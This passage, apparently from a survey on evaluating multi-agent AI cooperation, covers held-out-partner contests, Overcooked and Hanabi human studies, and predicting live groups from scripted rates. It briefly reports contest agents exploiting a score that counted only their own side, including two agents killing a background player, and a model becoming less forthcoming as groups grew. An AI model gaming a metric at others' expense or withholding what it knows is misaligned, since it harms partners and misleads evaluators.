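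An evaluator who checks scripted results against a live group should compare each model's rate after each kind of history, as well as the group's total.

### Contests with held-out partners

Two public contests tested whether agents could cooperate with partners the agents' designers had never seen. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 contest, in which teams developed agents for four games with 22 public scenarios. The organisers then tested the agents in 51 held-out scenarios with new background players. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best earlier baseline.

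The winning entry was a set of hand-written programs, one for each game, that could tell their own side from the background players, so this result is weaker evidence of successful transfer than it appears. Teams with high focal scores often left the background players with poor returns, and in one recorded episode two focal agents killed the only background player and then shared its territory. Holding out the partners prevented teams from memorising them but not from exploiting a score that counted only the focal side. The partners also weren't entirely held out, because teams received scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios during a ten-day practice phase and could adjust their agents. Trivedi and colleagues also found that the final scenarios resembled the public ones more than they had expected.

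Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the results to see which abilities had produced them. They used labels for what each scenario demanded, such as reciprocity or following a convention, and modelled an entry's expected score as a product of seven numbers:

score = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇

Here λⱼ is the entry's ability j if the scenario demands it, and otherwise a base rate that is the same for all seven abilities. The leading entries had high base rates, while some lower-scoring entries did better on reciprocity and conventions. Tešić and colleagues infer that the leaders gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't require cooperation.

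That inference is plausible, but the base rate doesn't measure it cleanly. The original list had 16 demands, and the reanalysis dropped those that didn't lower scores, so a scenario with none of the remaining seven could still have required another kind of cooperation. The model's predictive test was also easier than a test of transfer to new scenarios. Each scenario supplied up to 16 rows of data, and the researchers put 80% of all rows in the training set, so most test rows probably came from scenarios that also had rows in the training set.

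A second contest, in 2024, used language-model agents in written scenarios about haggling, strikes and alliances. All 25 teams built on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and submitted only the code around it. Smith and colleagues report that the average score on the held-out scenarios was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline. The expected score was 10 to 20 points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation or following a convention.

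Several participants said that their agents had scored much higher during development. Overfitting to the development partners could explain this, but the organisers also changed the settings and the number of players. Isolating the effect of the partners would require testing the agents with the new partners but the old settings and number of players. The contest's final stage also paired the best entries with each other. Comparing the two sets of scores would directly test whether a finalist's score with the organisers' players predicts its score with other finalists.

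### From automated partners to people

Research on the cooking game Overcooked established the practice of testing an agent with imitations of human players before testing it with people. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues trained such imitations on records of human games. Agents trained by self-play did much worse with the imitation than agents trained to work with a human model. A study with real people showed a weaker version of the same pattern. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues trained an agent with a varied population of self-play agents and their half-trained versions, using no human data. It scored higher than the alternatives with both unfamiliar agents and people, and people preferred it.

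The imitations therefore gave the right order in these cases, but only part of the advantage carried over. They also can't show whether people find the agent pleasant or confusing to work with, and people's opinions of a teammate don't depend only on the score.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) examined this with Hanabi. The researchers had a large set of programs play with each other, then chose eight for games with 241 people. Each person played four games with each of two programs and rated the programs on trust, understanding and teamwork. The table shows the correlations between several measures and those ratings, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

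| Measure | All eight programs | Without the random program |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play score | 0.447 | 0.168 |
| Cross-play score with runs of the same method | – | 0.234 |
| Cross-play score with unrelated programs | 0.370 | 0.047 |
| Variety of moves | −0.086 | 0.301 |
| Rate of discarding a card known to be playable | −0.447 | −0.200 |
| Score in the games with people | 0.350 | 0.203 |

One of the eight programs chose its moves at random. It scored very poorly and people disliked it, so including it made cross-play scores with unrelated programs look like a useful predictor of people's ratings. Without it, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. The program trained with Other-Play had the highest of these cross-play scores, 16.4 points, but people rated it low. A program trained with another method, off-belief learning, averaged only 13.5 and received one of the highest ratings.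 An evaluator who includes a very weak agent in a validation study should therefore also report the result without it.

Siu and colleagues emphasise that some scores from games without people predicted the ratings better than the score people achieved. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation of 0.234 covers only the five programs trained by reinforcement learning, while the 0.203 covers seven. There were hundreds of ratings, but each automated measure has one value per program, so seven programs give at most seven distinct values. Differences between individual raters also limit how high these correlations can be, so an automated score might predict a program's average rating better than the table suggests.

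During the games, participants could press a button when their partner's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the program played a card, that card was already known to be unplayable. Such moves were rare when programs played each other, at roughly 1% or less, so they would barely affect an average score even though human partners notice them at once.

### Predicting a live group before running it

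The most direct check is to use rates measured with scripts to predict what live groups will do, and then to run the groups. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Measure each model's rate after every history that seems relevant, using scripts.
2. Simulate each live group by drawing every member's moves from its measured rates, and record the predictions.
3. Run the live groups, including groups that mix different models.
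4. Report the error for each model in each group, beside the variation between repeated live runs.
5. Where the error is large, compare the model's rates after each history with the scripted ones.

In an invented example, two models ask each other for something every round. Model M is the earlier reciprocating model, which answers 90% of requests after help and 30% after a refusal. Model N answers 70% and 10%. If m and n are their long-run rates when paired with each other, then

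m = 0.3 + 0.6n and n = 0.1 + 0.6m

which gives about 56% for M and 44% for N.

| Model and partner | Predicted rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| M with a copy of M | 75% | 74% |
| N with a copy of N | 25% | 26% |
| M with N | 56% | 40% |
| N with M | 44% | 34% |

The average error of 7 points combines excellent predictions for copies with poor ones for the mixed pair. A cruder forecast would use only each agent's average response to scripts that helped half of the time, when M answered 60% of requests and N 40%. That forecast would miss by 13.5 points overall, so the conditional rates do improve accuracy across all the pairs. For the mixed pair, however, both methods miss by 13 points on average, so the extra measurement does not improve the predictions.

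Step 5 then shows where the problem lies. Suppose M answered only 60% of requests after N had helped, instead of 90%, while all the other rates were as measured. M must be treating N's help differently from the script's, perhaps because N's replies are curt. A script that uses N's wording would test this.

For groups made up of copies of one language model, researchers have done much of this. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), agents meet in pairs and try to settle on one of two words. The theory uses Pₖ(i, j), the probability that an agent with memory i will have memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. If xᵢ is the share of agents with memory i, a large population is in balance when

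xₖ = the sum over all i and j of xᵢ × xⱼ × Pₖ(i, j)

For most models and word pairs, the theory predicts that the population will settle on a single word. It predicts lasting mixtures in a few cases, such as "old" and "young" in large Llama populations, and these mixtures also appeared in direct simulations.

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) is closer still to the scripted method. It measures how likely one agent is to share a post when the prompt says how many contacts the agent has and how many of them have already shared it. It then uses established theory to predict from those rates how far the post will spread, and compares the prediction with full simulations. The agent's whole situation consists of two numbers and the post, so the prompts can easily cover the possible situations. A negotiation or a software project has far too many possible histories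 to cover this way.

Malenfant compares predicted with observed team success and reports a margin of error, but the individual accuracy rates come from live groups. Teams of live copies succeeded only if every member's final action was correct. In teams of ten GPT-5.6 Sol copies, members were correct 96% of the time, which predicts a team success rate of 0.96¹⁰ = 66.5% if their errors are independent. The observed rate was 68.9%, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. Because the prediction used accuracy rates from these same teams, the comparison tests whether errors are independent, not whether a rate carries over from one setting to another.

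Such a transfer failed badly for Claude Opus 4.8. In teams of two, its members were right 88.9% of the time, which would predict about 31% success for a team of ten. In real teams of ten, members were right only 14.7% of the time, so the teams can't have succeeded more often than that. The model had changed its policy as the group grew and became less direct about revealing what it knew.

Nobody appears to have carried out the full procedure, with rates from scripted partners and a reported error, for mixed groups of different language models. The collective-risk results of Huynh and colleagues come close. GPT-5.6 Luna gave 4.5 units per game beside five scripts that always gave the maximum, and 10.5 beside five live copies of the generous Grok 4.20. The earlier design with one live model among nine scripts could reveal a shift like Claude's before any live run, because the group size is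 the same.
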